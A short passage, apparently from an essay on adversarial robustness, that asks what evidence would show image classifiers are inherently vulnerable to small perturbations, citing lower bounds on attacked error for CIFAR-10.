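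The most persuasive evidence against inherent vulnerability would be a proof that a particular classifier is about as accurate as people on new photographs, under every change within a budget that leaves the correct label intact. The record on CIFAR-10 and human vision are weaker evidence because neither comes with such a guarantee.

Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the lowest failure rate that any classifier could achieve on a given set of pictures under attack. Researchers could repeat the calculation on larger and larger collections of photographs, using only pictures whose labels people agree on. For CIFAR-10's training pictures at the usual ℓ∞ budget, the minimum is about zero, while the best network fails on about 25% of attacked test pictures. If the minimum rose towards 25% as the collection grew, that would be the strongest evidence against the view that vulnerability is contingent,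 because no new design or training method could eliminate most of those failures.
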